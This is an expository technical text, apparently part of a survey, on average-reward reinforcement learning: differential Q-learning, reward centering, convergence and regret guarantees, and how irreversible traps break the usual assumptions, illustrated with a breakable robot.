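Suppose the repairable robot starts with all estimates at 0, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 1$. It works fast, earns 2 and doesn't break. The error is 2, so the estimated value of fast work and the estimated average reward $\bar R$ both rise to 0.2. After a second such step, the error is $2 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 1.8$, and both estimates rise to 0.38. Without breakdowns, they would approach 2. But each repair lowers the estimated values of the repair states, and each later breakdown then lowers the estimated value of fast work by some of that loss. With suitably shrinking step sizes, $\bar R$ settles at 1.82.

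The update in line 5 uses $\delta$ instead of the simpler $R - \bar R$, which would estimate the average reward of what the agent actually does, including its random actions. A robot that picks an action at random on 10% of its working steps averages 1.78, below the 1.82 it could get. Once the values and the average are correct, $\delta$ has an expected value of zero for every action, so exploration no longer biases the estimate.

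The convergence proof builds on the 2001 result. Lines 4 and 5 always change $\bar R$ by $\eta$ times the change in the table, so $\bar R$ equals $\eta$ times the sum of all entries minus a constant. Differential Q-learning is therefore a version of RVI Q-learning that uses this sum in place of a reference entry, on a problem with slightly shifted rewards.

Wan and colleagues compared RVI Q-learning and Differential Q-learning on a queuing task with 10 servers. Customers have priorities of 1, 2, 4 or 8, and the agent earns the priority of each customer it accepts. They ran each setting 30 times for 80,000 steps. Both algorithms typically began with a reward of about 2.2 per step, which corresponds to accepting everyone, and climbed to about 2.6. The best policy earns nearly 2.7. RVI Q-learning's speed depended strongly on which of the 88 state-action pairs served as the reference. It did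 poorly with pairs in which all 10 servers are free, because that rarely happens. Differential Q-learning did about equally well over a wide range of settings.

Wan and colleagues assume a communicating environment, which they say simplifies the definition of an optimal policy. This excludes, in their example, an environment with two sets of states and no path between them, where a learner would just do its best in whichever set it was in. That is reasonable if the agent can't influence which set it is in, but the breakable robot's own actions move it from the working state to the broken one.

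The assumption hides a problem that appears when differential Q-learning runs on that robot. Once the robot has broken for good, every step brings a reward of 0 and returns it to the same state, so $\delta = -\bar R$. The average reward estimate and the value of the broken state then fall in proportion. By the time the average reaches 0, the value has fallen by a total of $\bar R/\eta$, with $\bar R$ taken at the moment of the breakdown. If $\bar R$ was 1.8, the value falls by 1.8 for $\eta = 1$ and by 18 for $\eta = 0.1$, so the estimated loss depends on a setting of the algorithm and not on the damage. The loss also comes too late to affect the estimate for fast work, which changes only when the robot works fast, and the broken robot never will again.

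### Reward centering

Subtracting the average also helps methods that do discount. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell's 1962 work. If every policy has a single gain, the discounted value of a state is

$$v_\pi^\gamma(s) = \frac{r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + h_\pi(s) + e_\pi^\gamma(s)$$

where the last term goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The first term is the same in every state, so it doesn't help the agent choose, but a standard discounted method has to learn it separately for each one. In their example, an agent cycles through states A, B and C and earns 3 on the way from A to B, for an average of 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the three values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. After subtracting the common 100, they are 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, close to the differential values of 1, −1 and 0.

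Reward centering replaces each reward $R$ with $R - \bar R$ and leaves the rest of the discounted method as it was. For Q-learning, the error becomes $\delta = R - \bar R + \gamma\max_a Q(S',a) - Q(S,A)$, and setting $\gamma = 1$ turns the method into differential Q-learning. Naik and colleagues tested it on the same queuing task, with 50 runs for each learning curve. They also measured how large the learned values were in states that the agent visited toward the end of training:

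| Discount factor | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 4.78 | 12.95 | 26.57 | 267.91 | 1,434.47 |
| Centered Q-learning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

At $\gamma = 0.999$, an average reward of about 2.7 per step implies values of about 2,700. The uncentered agent's estimates had reached only about half that when training ended, which suggests that it was still learning the common offset. Its performance got worse at high discount factors, while the centered agent's kept improving all the way to $\gamma = 1$ for many settings.

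They then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. This doesn't change which policy is best in a continuing task, but ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the variants. With centering, the learning curves were similar. The results were much the same in three other tasks without resets: moving a puck to changing targets, balancing a pendulum and catching falling fruit. Some of these agents used neural networks.

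How the agent estimates the average also matters. In a seven-state test, the policy being evaluated had an average reward of 0.25, but the agent collected its data with a policy that went right more often. A running average of the observed rewards settled at around 0.5. Updating the average with the temporal-difference error $\delta$ gave an estimate much closer to 0.25.

These results weaken one objection to discounting, that learning becomes unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. We must still choose $\gamma$ above an unknown threshold, but setting it higher than necessary does less harm. Naik and colleagues also suggest that an agent could raise its discount factor during its life, since it can recompute the offset $\bar R/(1-\gamma)$ immediately.

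Centering relies on shifting every state's value by the same amount. In an episodic maze with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, centering makes every reward 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to hurry. When damage is permanent, centering preserves the ranking of policies, because it lowers every policy's value equally, but it doesn't make the values small. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a robot that always works safely has a value of 1,000 while it works and 0 once it is broken. Subtracting its average reward of 1 per step turns these into 0 and −1,000. The difference of 1,000 remains because it is the permanent loss from breaking.

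### What the convergence proofs cover

Convergence has been harder to prove for average-reward methods than for discounted ones. With a discount factor $\gamma$, each exact update of the whole value table shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Without discounting, the update is guaranteed only not to increase that error. The optimality equation also has infinitely many solutions, since adding a constant to every value in one solution gives another.

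*On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) extended the convergence proof for RVI Q-learning to weakly communicating environments. In these environments, the agent can get from any state to any other, except for some states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does, and solutions can differ by more than a constant. In *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025) report gaps in two earlier proofs that the estimates stay bounded. The 2001 paper relied on an unproven assertion, and later work by Wan, Naik and Sutton used an incorrect argument. Yu and colleagues closed the gaps in a companion paper. They also gave conditions under which the estimates approach a single solution instead of drifting among several.

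None of these results gives a convergence rate. *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean squared error in the optimality equation falls in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ iterations, so reducing the root-mean-square error tenfold takes about 100 times as many iterations. An earlier analysis that used only the no-growth property gave an error of roughly $n^{-1/10}$, which would require 10 billion times as many iterations for the same improvement. The new bound assumes only that the environment is finite and weakly communicating.

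However, the bound's constants are enormous. They grow as distant states take longer to reach from one another and as the gap between the best and second-best policies shrinks. For the repairable robot, which has only 11 states, the bound contains a factor of more than $10^{22}$. Real learning is surely much faster, but a designer can't work out from the theorem how long to wait.

The setting of the proof matters more for an agent that can't be reset. Kar and colleagues analyze synchronous learning, in which every iteration draws a fresh outcome for every action in every state. Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) also analyze synchronous learning in *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, and prove a similar rate for actions that last several steps. An agent in a real environment is in one state at a time, so to learn synchronously it needs a simulator or a person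 who can put the environment into any state on demand, which amounts to a reset at every step.

Yu and colleagues don't need synchronous updates, but they do require the learner to keep updating every action in every state, at frequencies that don't fall toward zero. An agent that learns from a single run can do this only if it can return to every state. A weakly communicating environment can include states that the agent leaves for good, so the extension to such states is useful mainly to learners with other sources of data.

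Other recent work has relaxed the assumptions about the environment but kept this one. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) also assumes only weak communication, whereas many earlier papers assumed that the effect of the starting state fades quickly under every policy. Average reward is still a minority subject. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) builds its book-length theory on discounted and episodic models.

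### Losses that leave the gain unchanged

A one-time loss of size $K$ lowers the average over $n$ steps by $K/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the repairable robot wrecks a machine worth a million on its first day and then works as before, its gain is still 1.82. Wrecking the machine may be irreversible, but it doesn't lead into a trap, because the robot can still earn as much per step as before.

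Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give an example in which a learning algorithm makes this kind of mistake. An agent must reach an exit, after which it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. It can go directly to the exit and incur a one-off penalty of $K$, or take a route one step longer and collect a reward of 2 on the way. Both plans have a long-run average reward of 1, so an algorithm that guarantees only the highest average reward may choose the direct route, however large $K$ is.

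In a communicating environment, no finite series of mistakes lowers the best achievable gain. Yu and Heidt write that mistakes in such an environment "can always be undone". The agent can always get back to where it was, but it can't recover the reward it lost in the meantime. That loss drops out of the calculation only because average reward gives it no weight. So even without a reset, a mistake counts under this objective only if it reduces the agent's future rate of reward.

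Because of the same limit, even a tiny risk of a trap can determine which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose each fast step has a one-in-a-trillion chance of breaking the robot permanently. At ten steps per second, the robot would last about 3,000 years on average and earn twice as much as a safe one until it broke. Its gain would still be 0, lower than the safe robot's gain of 1.

### Bias optimality

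Differential values include the one-off losses that gain leaves out, so they can break ties between policies with equal gain. A policy is bias optimal if, from every starting state, it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) uses this definition and notes that such a policy always exists in a finite problem. In the exit example, the longer route has the higher bias by $K + 1$, because it avoids the loss of $K$ and collects 2 but delays the reward of 1 per step by one step.

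Solving the optimality equation isn't enough to find a bias-optimal policy. In a second example from Yu and Heidt, an agent in state $x$ can stay there for nothing or move permanently to state $z$, where it also earns nothing. In one version, the move brings a one-off reward of 1. Both choices have a gain of 0. With $h(z) = 0$, the optimality equation for $x$ is

$$h(x) = \max\big[h(x),\, 1\big]$$

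and every $h(x)$ of at least 1 satisfies it. An algorithm that arrives at $h(x) = 5$ has solved the equation, but its policy is to stay in $x$ forever and never collect the 1.

Finding bias-optimal policies therefore takes extra work. According to *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021), Mahadevan's 1996 method was the only earlier Q-learning method that could find them. It estimates the gain, the bias and one further quantity together. The 2021 method first maximizes gain and, once that seems to have converged, switches to maximizing bias, using a penalty to keep the search among the policies with the best gain. Yu and Heidt approximate the best bias with discounted values and then solve a second average-reward problem built from the result.

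Gain and bias are the first two levels of a hierarchy that connects average reward to discounting. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used it to compare algorithms. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines a policy $\pi^*$ as $n$-discount optimal if, for every state $s$ and every other policy $\pi$,

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)^{-n}\big(v_{\pi^*}^\gamma(s) - v_\pi^\gamma(s)\big) \ge 0$$

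For $n = -1$ this is gain optimality, and for $n = 0$ it is bias optimality. A one-off loss of $K$ lowers discounted value by about $K$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. The formula multiplies this difference by $1-\gamma$ when $n = -1$, so it goes to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but leaves it unchanged when $n = 0$. Higher levels separate policies that are still tied, for example because they earn the same extra reward at different times. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) defines Blackwell optimal policies as those that are optimal at every level. A discounted agent whose $\gamma$ is above the Blackwell threshold therefore counts one-off losses without any special method.

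Bias can also rank the softmax policies of the robot that can break for good, which all have a gain of 0. Their bias is the total the robot earns before it breaks. If the robot works fast with probability $p$ at each step, on average it lasts $100/p$ steps and earns $1 + p$ per step, for a total of $100(1+p)/p$. The total is 200 if it always works fast and 100,100 if it works fast on one step in a thousand. Bias therefore favors caution, but no softmax policy is best, because a smaller $p$ always gives a larger total.

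When two policies have different gains, a bias-optimal agent prefers the one with the higher gain, however small the difference and whatever their biases. Suppose the robot can destroy something worth a billion units of reward to earn 0.001 more per step from then on. A bias-optimal robot would do it, even though it would need a trillion steps to make up the loss.

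## Do the learning guarantees assume that every mistake can be undone?

Most convergence proofs for average-reward methods assume that the agent can return to every state that matters in the long run. Guarantees that limit how much reward an agent loses while learning also depend on which states it can return to, and researchers sort environments into five classes on that basis.

### Five classes of environment

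For example, a robot in a two-room building might earn a reward of 1 per step in room A and none in room B. The class of the environment depends on how the robot can move between the rooms.

| Class | Condition | Two-room example | Can one bad action lower the best achievable average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergodic | Every policy keeps visiting every state | At random moments a conveyor belt carries the robot to the other room, whatever it does | No |
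| Unichain | Every policy ends up in a single recurring set of states | The robot can stay in A or visit B, but it always has to leave B after one step | No |
| Communicating | From every state, some policy reaches every other state | The door opens both ways, and the robot can stay in either room | No |
| Weakly communicating | Communicating, except for states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does | The same rooms, but the robot starts in a delivery crate and can't get back into it | No |
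| Multichain, and not weakly communicating | Some policy can settle in one of several separate regions, and the agent can't get from each region to every other | The door from A to B locks behind the robot | Yes |

If the door opens both ways, a robot that wanders into B can walk back and loses only a few steps' reward. In a unichain environment, each policy ends up in a single set of recurring states wherever it starts, so its average reward is the same from every starting state. The best achievable average reward is therefore also the same from every state. A single step can reduce the long-run rate of reward the robot can achieve only in the last row.

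A multichain environment doesn't necessarily contain a trap. In the building with the open door, the policy of staying put can keep the robot in either room, although it is free to leave. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) notes that policies that never use some actions can split a weakly communicating environment in this way. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, define "multichain" so broadly that it includes all the other classes. A trap requires an environment that is multichain and not weakly communicating. Yu and Heidt's examples are a steep slope that an agent can't climb back up and a risky route that damages its components.

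A weakly communicating environment can still contain permanent damage if no policy can avoid it. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of breaking at each fast step and a one-in-a-million chance at each safe step. It eventually breaks whatever it does, so the working state, like the delivery crate, is one it leaves for good. The best achievable average reward is 0 from both the working and broken states, however long the robot lasts.

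### Regret and optimism in one unbroken run

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure a learner by the reward it misses during learning, not by the policy it ends up with. If $\rho^*$ is the best achievable average reward, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\Delta(T) = T\rho^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t$$

If regret grows in proportion to $T$, the learner collects reward at a permanently lower rate than the best policy. If regret grows more slowly, for example like $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per step goes to zero.

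Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows a principle known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. When the learner doesn't know how good something is, it acts on the best estimate that the data still allow. It repeats four steps:

1. It uses its past experience to estimate the mean reward and the transition probabilities for each action in each state.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. After $N$ tries of an action, the margin is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Any environment within all the margins counts as plausible.
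3. It looks for the plausible environment and the policy that together give the highest average reward.
4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in the current phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it goes back to step 1.

Jaksch and colleagues call these phases "episodes", but nothing resets between them.

Optimism works because the policy either earns as much as the optimistic estimate, in which case there is no regret, or earns less and gives the learner data that correct the estimate. But this correction helps only if the learner can still act on it.

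How long the learner may need to recover from a bad choice depends on the diameter $D$ of the environment. This is the largest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the fastest policy:

$$D = \max_{s \ne s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\big]$$

For an environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

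$$\Delta(T) \le 34\, D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

A short argument gives the main factors in this bound. In the optimistic model, no state can be worth more than $D$ above another, because an agent in the worse state could reach the better one in $D$ steps on average and would lose at most 1 in reward per step. An error in the estimated transition probabilities therefore reduces the reward per step by at most about $D$ times its size. After $N$ tries of an action, that error is around $\sqrt{S/N}$. Adding $1/\sqrt{N}$ over all the tries of one action gives about $2\sqrt{N}$, and with $T$ steps spread over $SA$ combinations of state and action, the sum is at most about $2\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying $D$, $\sqrt{S}$ and $\sqrt{SAT}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

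They also prove that no learner can do much better in general. For any learner and any sufficiently large $S$, $A$ and $D$, there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{DSAT} \quad \text{for } T \ge DSA$$

Both bounds grow with $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They differ by a factor of about $\sqrt{DS}$, and *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (Anselmi, Gaujal and Rebuffi, 2023) cites later algorithms that nearly close this gap. The constants are far from practical. The repairable robot has a diameter of only 109 steps, but with $\delta = 0.05$ the upper bound exceeds the most the robot could lose until it has taken more than 100 billion steps.

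### When the diameter is infinite

If a single state has no way back, $D$ is infinite. The upper bound is then infinite too, although a learner with rewards between 0 and 1 can't lose more than $T$. The lower bound applies only when $T$ is at least $DSA$, which cannot happen when $D$ is infinite. Neither bound therefore gives any information about how a learner does in an environment with a trap. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that a finite diameter "seems necessary for interesting bounds", because exploration may take the learner into a bad part of the environment, from which it may need up to $D$ steps to return.

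A diameter that is finite but very large causes much the same problem. Suppose that $D$ is as large as the condition $T \ge DSA$ allows, so $D = T/(SA)$. The lower bound then becomes

$$0.015\sqrt{\frac{T}{SA}\cdot SAT} = 0.015\,T$$

With 10 states, 10 actions and a million steps, this corresponds to a diameter of 10,000 and an expected regret of at least 15,000. If the diameter grows in proportion to the length of the run, the learner loses the same share of the reward however long the run is. So the agent has to be able to recover from every mistake in a time that is short compared with its lifetime.

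Optimism can lead the learner into a real trap. UCRL2 assumes that states it has never visited give the highest possible reward. For the robot that can break for good, "broken" is such a state until the first breakdown. Working fast earns 2 per step, and before that breakdown the robot has no evidence against it. The estimate for safe work falls toward 1 as the robot tries it. An optimistic robot therefore ends up working fast until it breaks, and from then on its regret grows by 1 at every step.

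### REGAL and the span of the bias

Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, replace the diameter with a smaller quantity. This is the span of the best policy's bias (differential value) $h^*$, the difference between its highest and lowest values:

$$\mathrm{sp}(h^*) = \max_s h^*(s) - \min_s h^*(s)$$

The diameter measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, while the span measures how much reward the agent misses by starting in a worse state. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is never larger than the diameter, because the agent loses at most 1 unit of reward on each step toward the better state.

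The span can be finite even when the diameter is infinite. In an example from Bartlett and Tewari, an agent receives a reward of slightly less than 1 per step in one state and 1 per step in a second state, which it can never leave. Suppose the reward in the first state is 0.9 and each attempt to move succeeds with a probability of 1%. The agent needs 100 attempts on average, and each yields 0.1 less than a step in the second state, so the span is 10. The diameter is infinite because the agent can't return to the first state. This environment isn't weakly communicating, since the agent could stay in the first state forever. But the best achievable average reward is 1 from both states, so the span is still well defined.

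The REGAL algorithm works much like UCRL2 but is less optimistic. Instead of choosing the plausible environment $M$ with the highest average reward $\rho^*(M)$, it maximizes

$$\rho^*(M) - C\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*(M))$$

where $C$ sets the size of a penalty on environments in which the starting state matters a great deal. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most of order $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)\,S\sqrt{AT}$.

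Choosing the right value of $C$ requires knowing in advance how often the agent will visit each state in the coming phase. Bartlett and Tewari therefore also give a version that needs only an upper limit on the span, and a third that needs no such limit. However, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) report a major flaw in the third version's proof in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*.

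REGAL therefore allows irreversible changes that leave the best achievable average reward the same. In the example above, the agent can't go back but has no reason to. If the door leads from the better room to the worse one, an agent that starts in the better room can earn 1 more at every step than one that starts in the worse room. The gap between their totals grows without limit, so no finite span describes it. Bartlett and Tewari exclude such environments, because the agent might be in a state from which it can't reach the best rewards.

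### TUCRL and states that the agent can't reach

Fruit and colleagues present TUCRL as the first algorithm to explore efficiently in any finite Markov decision process without prior knowledge. They wanted it to work even when the designer's description of the problem includes states that can't be reached. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to get up a hill, each state is a position and a speed. A designer usually includes every combination, but the car can't reach some of them. At the left edge of the track, for example, it can't be moving right at high speed, because it would have needed a run-up from farther left.

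UCRL2 assigns these impossible states the highest reward and a small probability of being reachable, so it keeps trying to reach them. TUCRL limits this search. If the agent has tried an action in some state more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times by step $t$ and the action has never led to a new state, TUCRL sets the probability that it ever will to zero. With $S = 500$ states and $A = 6$ actions, the threshold is about 32 tries after 3 million steps. Because the threshold rises with time, TUCRL occasionally drops this assumption and tries the action again.

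The regret of TUCRL is at most of order

$$D_C\sqrt{\Gamma_C S_C A T}$$

up to logarithmic factors and an added term for the early phase. Here $S_C$ is the number of states in the communicating part of the environment where the agent starts, $D_C$ is the diameter of that part, and $\Gamma_C$ is the largest number of states that one action there can lead to. Unreachable states no longer affect the main term. The early phase can be long, since its term grows with $D_C^2 S^3 A$.

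Fruit and colleagues compared TUCRL with UCRL2 on a taxi simulation in which 100 of the 500 states were unreachable. They averaged the results over 20 runs and multiplied the theoretical margins of error by 0.01. UCRL2's regret grew in proportion to time, while TUCRL learned the task. When they removed the unreachable states, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

They also prove a limit on what any learner can achieve here. In their example, an agent in state $x$ can take a safe action that earns 1/2 per step, or try an action that earns nothing but has an unknown probability $\varepsilon$ of leading to state $y$, where it can earn 1 per step. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent should stop trying. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny but positive, it should keep trying until it succeeds. Fruit and colleagues prove that no learner can do both of the following:

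- reach low regret for every positive $\varepsilon$, within a number of steps that grows only as a power of $1/\varepsilon$
- keep its regret down to a power of $\log T$ when $\varepsilon$ is zero

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so the agent needs about 100 tries. A learner that tries about $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ steps makes that many in about 10,000 steps. A learner that tries only about $\ln T$ times needs around $e^{100}$ steps, or more than $10^{43}$. But if $y$ is unreachable, the frequent tries add about 500 to the regret over a million steps, while the rare ones add about 7. Fruit and colleagues argue that a learner should accept the larger regret. TUCRL does so, and its regret in such environments grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

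The claim to cover any finite environment depends on a condition that the paper calls Assumption 1. In a weakly communicating environment, the agent has to start in the communicating part. For multichain environments, Fruit and colleagues restate the condition to require that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. All other states are irrelevant because the agent never visits them.

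This condition allows states that the agent can't reach but excludes states that it can reach and can't leave. The robot that can break for good doesn't meet the condition, because it can get from "working" to "broken" but not back. The same environment meets the condition if the robot starts out broken, because "working" is then unreachable, and TUCRL learns to stop trying to reach it.

Fruit and colleagues argue that the condition is fairly common in practice, and point out that every task with resets satisfies it. Their examples are Mountain Car, balancing a pole on a cart, Atari video games and the taxi task. The theory describes one unbroken run, but the practical support for its assumption comes from tasks where something outside the agent returns it to the start.

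### Two doors

A short proof shows that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose a learner faces two doors that look the same, and whichever one it goes through locks behind it. In world 1, the left door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and the right door leads to a room that never gives any reward. In world 2, the rooms are swapped. The learner doesn't know which world it is in.

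Let $p$ be the probability that it goes left. This probability is the same in both worlds, because everything the learner has seen up to that point is the same. An agent that knows the world earns $T$ in the $T$ steps after the choice. The learner's expected regret is therefore

$$(1-p)\,T \;\text{ in world 1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad p\,T \;\text{ in world 2}$$

These add up to $T$, so at least one of them is $T/2$ or more. $\blacksquare$

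A better algorithm, more computing power or a random choice can only change $p$. Waiting in front of the doors yields 1 less reward per step than the best policy and provides no information. The learner finds out which world it is in from the first reward after its choice, but by then it can no longer use the information.

The proof also works for less extreme cases. If the worse room gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 0, the expected regret in one of the worlds is at least $0.05\,T$, which still grows in proportion to time. With $k$ doors and one good room, in at least one world the learner picks the good door with probability at most $1/k$, so its expected regret is at least $(1-1/k)\,T$. For 10 doors, this bound is 90% of the reward it could have collected.

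*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) also constructs a case in which every policy's regret grows in proportion to $T$, and shows that assuming weak communication rules it out.

The doors also show why TUCRL's approach to unreachable states doesn't extend to inescapable ones. The agent loses only one step's reward each time it fails to open a door, so it can try $\sqrt{T}$ times without losing too much reward. But if a door locks behind it, the agent can't go back to try again, and that single attempt can lose it all the reward in the rest of its life.

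The proof rules out any guarantee of low regret, compared with the best policy from the start, that holds in every finite environment and relies only on the learner's own trial and error. But it assumes that nothing distinguishes the doors beforehand, so it doesn't rule out learning to avoid traps with the help of a sign on the door, a warning from someone who has been inside, or experience with similar doors.

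### What recent papers assume

*Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) states that non-trivial regret bounds require some constraint on how the environment's states connect, and it assumes a communicating environment. Papers from 2025 and 2026 make similar assumptions, although several present theirs as a step toward greater generality.

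Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach*, study methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly. Earlier regret guarantees for such methods assumed ergodicity, which Ganesh and Aggarwal call difficult to verify or justify in practice. They assume only that the environment is unichain, and their algorithm learns in one continuous run without a simulator. The algorithm's regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

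Their condition applies only to the policies that the agent can represent, so even a robot that can break for good can meet it. Suppose every available policy works fast on at least one step in a thousand. Like the softmax policies in the earlier example, they all end in the broken state and average 0. Each policy therefore has a single recurring set of states, as the condition requires. Since no available policy averages more than 0, a robot that breaks immediately has no regret by this measure.

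Boone and Gaujal (2025), in *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes*, assume a communicating environment. They study the periods late in a single run when the learner performs poorly because it has gone back to check an action that looked bad. Under UCRL2's rule for ending a phase, these periods keep getting longer. Boone and Gaujal end phases sooner, so the losses after each return to exploration grow logarithmically instead of linearly. They prove this for ergodic environments, and for communicating ones in which the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible. They also note that such checks are generally inevitable. Even an experienced learner therefore keeps returning to actions it has good reason to avoid, which is acceptable only if it can recover from them.

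Other recent work assumes weak communication, including the paper on learning from a single trajectory and *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which bounds the number of samples a learner needs when the true environment may differ from its model. Both papers allow policies that settle in separate regions. Moving from ergodic to unichain to weakly communicating environments is progress because it covers many more systems. But in all these classes, the best achievable average reward is the same from every state, so no action can lower it.

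The assumption is most surprising in work on safety. Yu, Baek and Lee motivate their paper with collisions of self-driving cars, robots that damage their surroundings and treatments that harm patients. Their agent must maximize its average reward while keeping a second average, which measures safety, above a threshold. They assume a weakly communicating environment, and their bounds on both regret and total violation of the safety constraint grow like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that allows a total violation of about 10,000 in a million steps. This may be acceptable for a limit on energy use or delays, but later improvement can't make up for a fatal collision. Yu, Baek and Lee discuss extending their central theorem to multichain environments and explain that the proof may fail there.

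### Systems built to recover

The best defense of these assumptions is that they fit many systems that engineers control. Anselmi and colleagues study a processor that handles a queue of jobs and can run at different speeds. Running faster uses more energy but reduces the number of jobs that miss their deadlines. Jobs that miss their deadline leave the queue, so it tends to empty even if the processor stops. Every policy gives an ergodic process, and no choice of speed does permanent harm, so the system can recover without a reset.

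This example also shows that a huge diameter isn't always a problem. With $S$ states, the diameter grows at least in proportion to $S^{S-2}$, because a nearly full queue is extremely unlikely. For 12 states, this is about 60 billion. Anselmi and colleagues prove that a slightly modified UCRL2 has regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$, with a factor that doesn't depend on the number of states or the diameter, whereas the standard bounds would suggest that learning is hopeless. Regret stays low because the agent rarely visits the unlikely states, so it loses little by not knowing them well.

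That argument depends on the rare states being harmless. In a system with a trap, the most important state may be one the agent has never visited, and one visit is enough to lower the agent's reward permanently. Yu and Heidt consider a wider range of real systems than the queue example does, and write that essentially any system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

Both views can be right about the same machine, because the class depends on what the designer includes in the state. A model that tracks only the number of waiting jobs is ergodic. If running at top speed can burn out the processor and there is no spare, adding a burnt-out state makes the model multichain, and the regret guarantee no longer applies.

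## What can be learned when some actions are irreversible?

Most learning guarantees for average reward assume that the best achievable average is the same from every state, so no action can lower it. The underlying theory also allows this average to differ between states, in which case falling into a trap means moving to a state where the best achievable average is lower.

### Two nested equations

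Write $g^*(s)$ for the highest gain (average reward) that any policy achieves from state $s$. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) notes that an optimal average reward always exists, even in a multichain environment. If a policy can settle in several separate regions, its gain from $s$ is an average over those regions, weighted by the chance of ending up in each. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this fact to explain why starting states can have different gains:

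$$g_\pi(s) = \sum_C \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{end up in } C \mid s)\; r_C$$

Here $r_C$ is the average reward per step that the policy earns once it has settled in region $C$. Suppose a robot slides down a chute, with a 30% chance of landing in a room where it earns 5 per step and a 70% chance of landing in one where it earns nothing. If it can't leave either room, its gain is 1.5.

The best gains satisfy two equations. The first compares actions only by the long-run rate that they leave within reach. With $S'$ for the next state, it is

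$$g(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[g(S') \mid s,a\big]$$

Let $K(s)$ be the set of actions that attain this maximum. The second equation is the usual average-reward optimality equation, but the agent may choose only from these actions:

$$g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in K(s)} \Big( r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[h(S') \mid s,a\big] \Big)$$

So the agent first rules out every action that lowers the best long-run rate it can expect, and only then considers the rewards. If $g$ is the same in every state, the first equation rules out no actions, so the second is enough.

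The robot that can break for good shows how the two work together. As before, $g(\text{broken}) = 0$. For the working robot, which has a 1% chance of breaking at each fast step, the first equation is

$$g(\text{working}) = \max\big[\,g(\text{working}),\; 0.99\, g(\text{working}) + 0.01 \times 0\,\big]$$

Safe work preserves the robot's long-run rate, while fast work preserves only 99% of it. If that rate is positive, only safe work attains the maximum, so the second equation becomes $g + h = 1 + h$ and $g(\text{working}) = 1$. The rate cannot be 0, because that leads to the same contradiction as the single equation did.

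So the pair of equations gives the right answer, but only with the restriction to $K(s)$. Without it, the second equation would favor fast work by 2 to 1 when $h = 0$ in both states, which is a valid solution here.

Yu and Heidt call the classical theory of these environments well understood, and the works they build on date from 1973 to 1988. A designer who knew all the probabilities could therefore compute how to avoid a trap before Schwartz introduced R-learning in 1993. Methods for learning this from experience came much later. *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the need for several optimality equations that behave differently. Discounted methods could avoid this difficulty if the discount factor was above the Blackwell threshold, which is unknown. Yu and Heidt believe that their 2026 algorithms are the first to learn average-reward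 policies in any finite environment without discounting and with almost no prior model of it.

### Learning one region at a time

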